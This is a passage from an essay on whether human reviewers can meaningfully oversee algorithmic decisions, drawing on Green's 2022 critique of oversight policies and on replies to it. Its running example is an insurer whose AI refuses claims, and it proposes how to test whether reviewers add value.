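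The standards bodies may publish soon after the comment period. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that they may publish key AI drafts without a further formal vote if the first vote is positive. The European Ombudsman has pointed out that the Commission must then verify that a standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. Once it is cited, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets those requirements. Following the standard would remain voluntary, and the presumption would not be evidence that a particular insurer's reviewers catch errors.

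### Whether people can do the oversight that policy assigns them

Better tests are of little use if no design would let people pass them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people cannot do what most of them expect. People follow wrong advice, override correct advice, and have trouble judging how good an algorithm is. Green argues that the policies then do harm by making faulty algorithms seem acceptable. Officials can adopt an algorithm because of a safeguard that does not work, then blame the operator when the algorithm fails.

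He proposes shifting the burden of proof to government agencies. Before an agency uses an algorithm for a decision, it should have to justify doing so at all and produce evidence that people can oversee the algorithm as planned. The public should then be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead. His proposal is for government agencies, but the demand for evidence applies equally to a company, such as an insurer, that tells customers a person checks every refusal.

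One reply to Green is that most failures come from badly designed jobs rather than a fixed human limit. Sterz and colleagues set out the conditions a person needs to oversee a system effectively. Langer and colleagues argue that meeting them depends on how the technology is designed, how people are chosen and trained, and how the work is arranged. Some experimental results support this view. People in the maze experiments accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation made errors easy to see, and people who were better than the AI at identifying birds improved on its results. Green could answer that few real jobs resemble either experiment.

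As it stands, the reply also lets no result count against the theory, because defenders can explain any failure of oversight by saying that some condition was missing, for instance that the reviewers knew too little or were too tired. To make the theory testable, they would have to specify the conditions in advance, including an agreed workload, screen and training, and have an independent assessor confirm that the team meets them before anyone measures the results.

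The test could run for at least a year with working reviewers, randomly assigning claims to ordinary review or to the improved design. The senior adjuster can again measure what each group adds to the AI by reworking only the overridden files. Reviewer A's 40 correct overrides and ten wrong ones are very unlikely to be luck. A team that made 35 correct and 25 wrong overrides each week would need about five weeks of claims to have a good chance of showing that it beats the AI. It would need longer to show that one design is better than the other: four or five months if the improved design produced ten more right decisions per 1,000 claims.

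Green's position would gain support if teams that met every agreed condition still did no better than the AI alone, or if their early gains disappeared as they grew used to it. The reply would gain support if the improved design kept beating both ordinary review and the AI alone, at several organisations and at a workload they could sustain. A mixed result is quite possible, with people adding a lot on storm claims and nothing on windscreen claims.

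The insurer can gather some of this evidence before deployment, as Green wants. It can have reviewers work through old claims with known answers, or run the AI without showing staff its output while they decide claims as before, and then test reviewers on the AI's real mistakes. Neither method can show how people will behave after a year of watching the AI be right 95% of the time, so the insurer would have to repeat the test after deployment.
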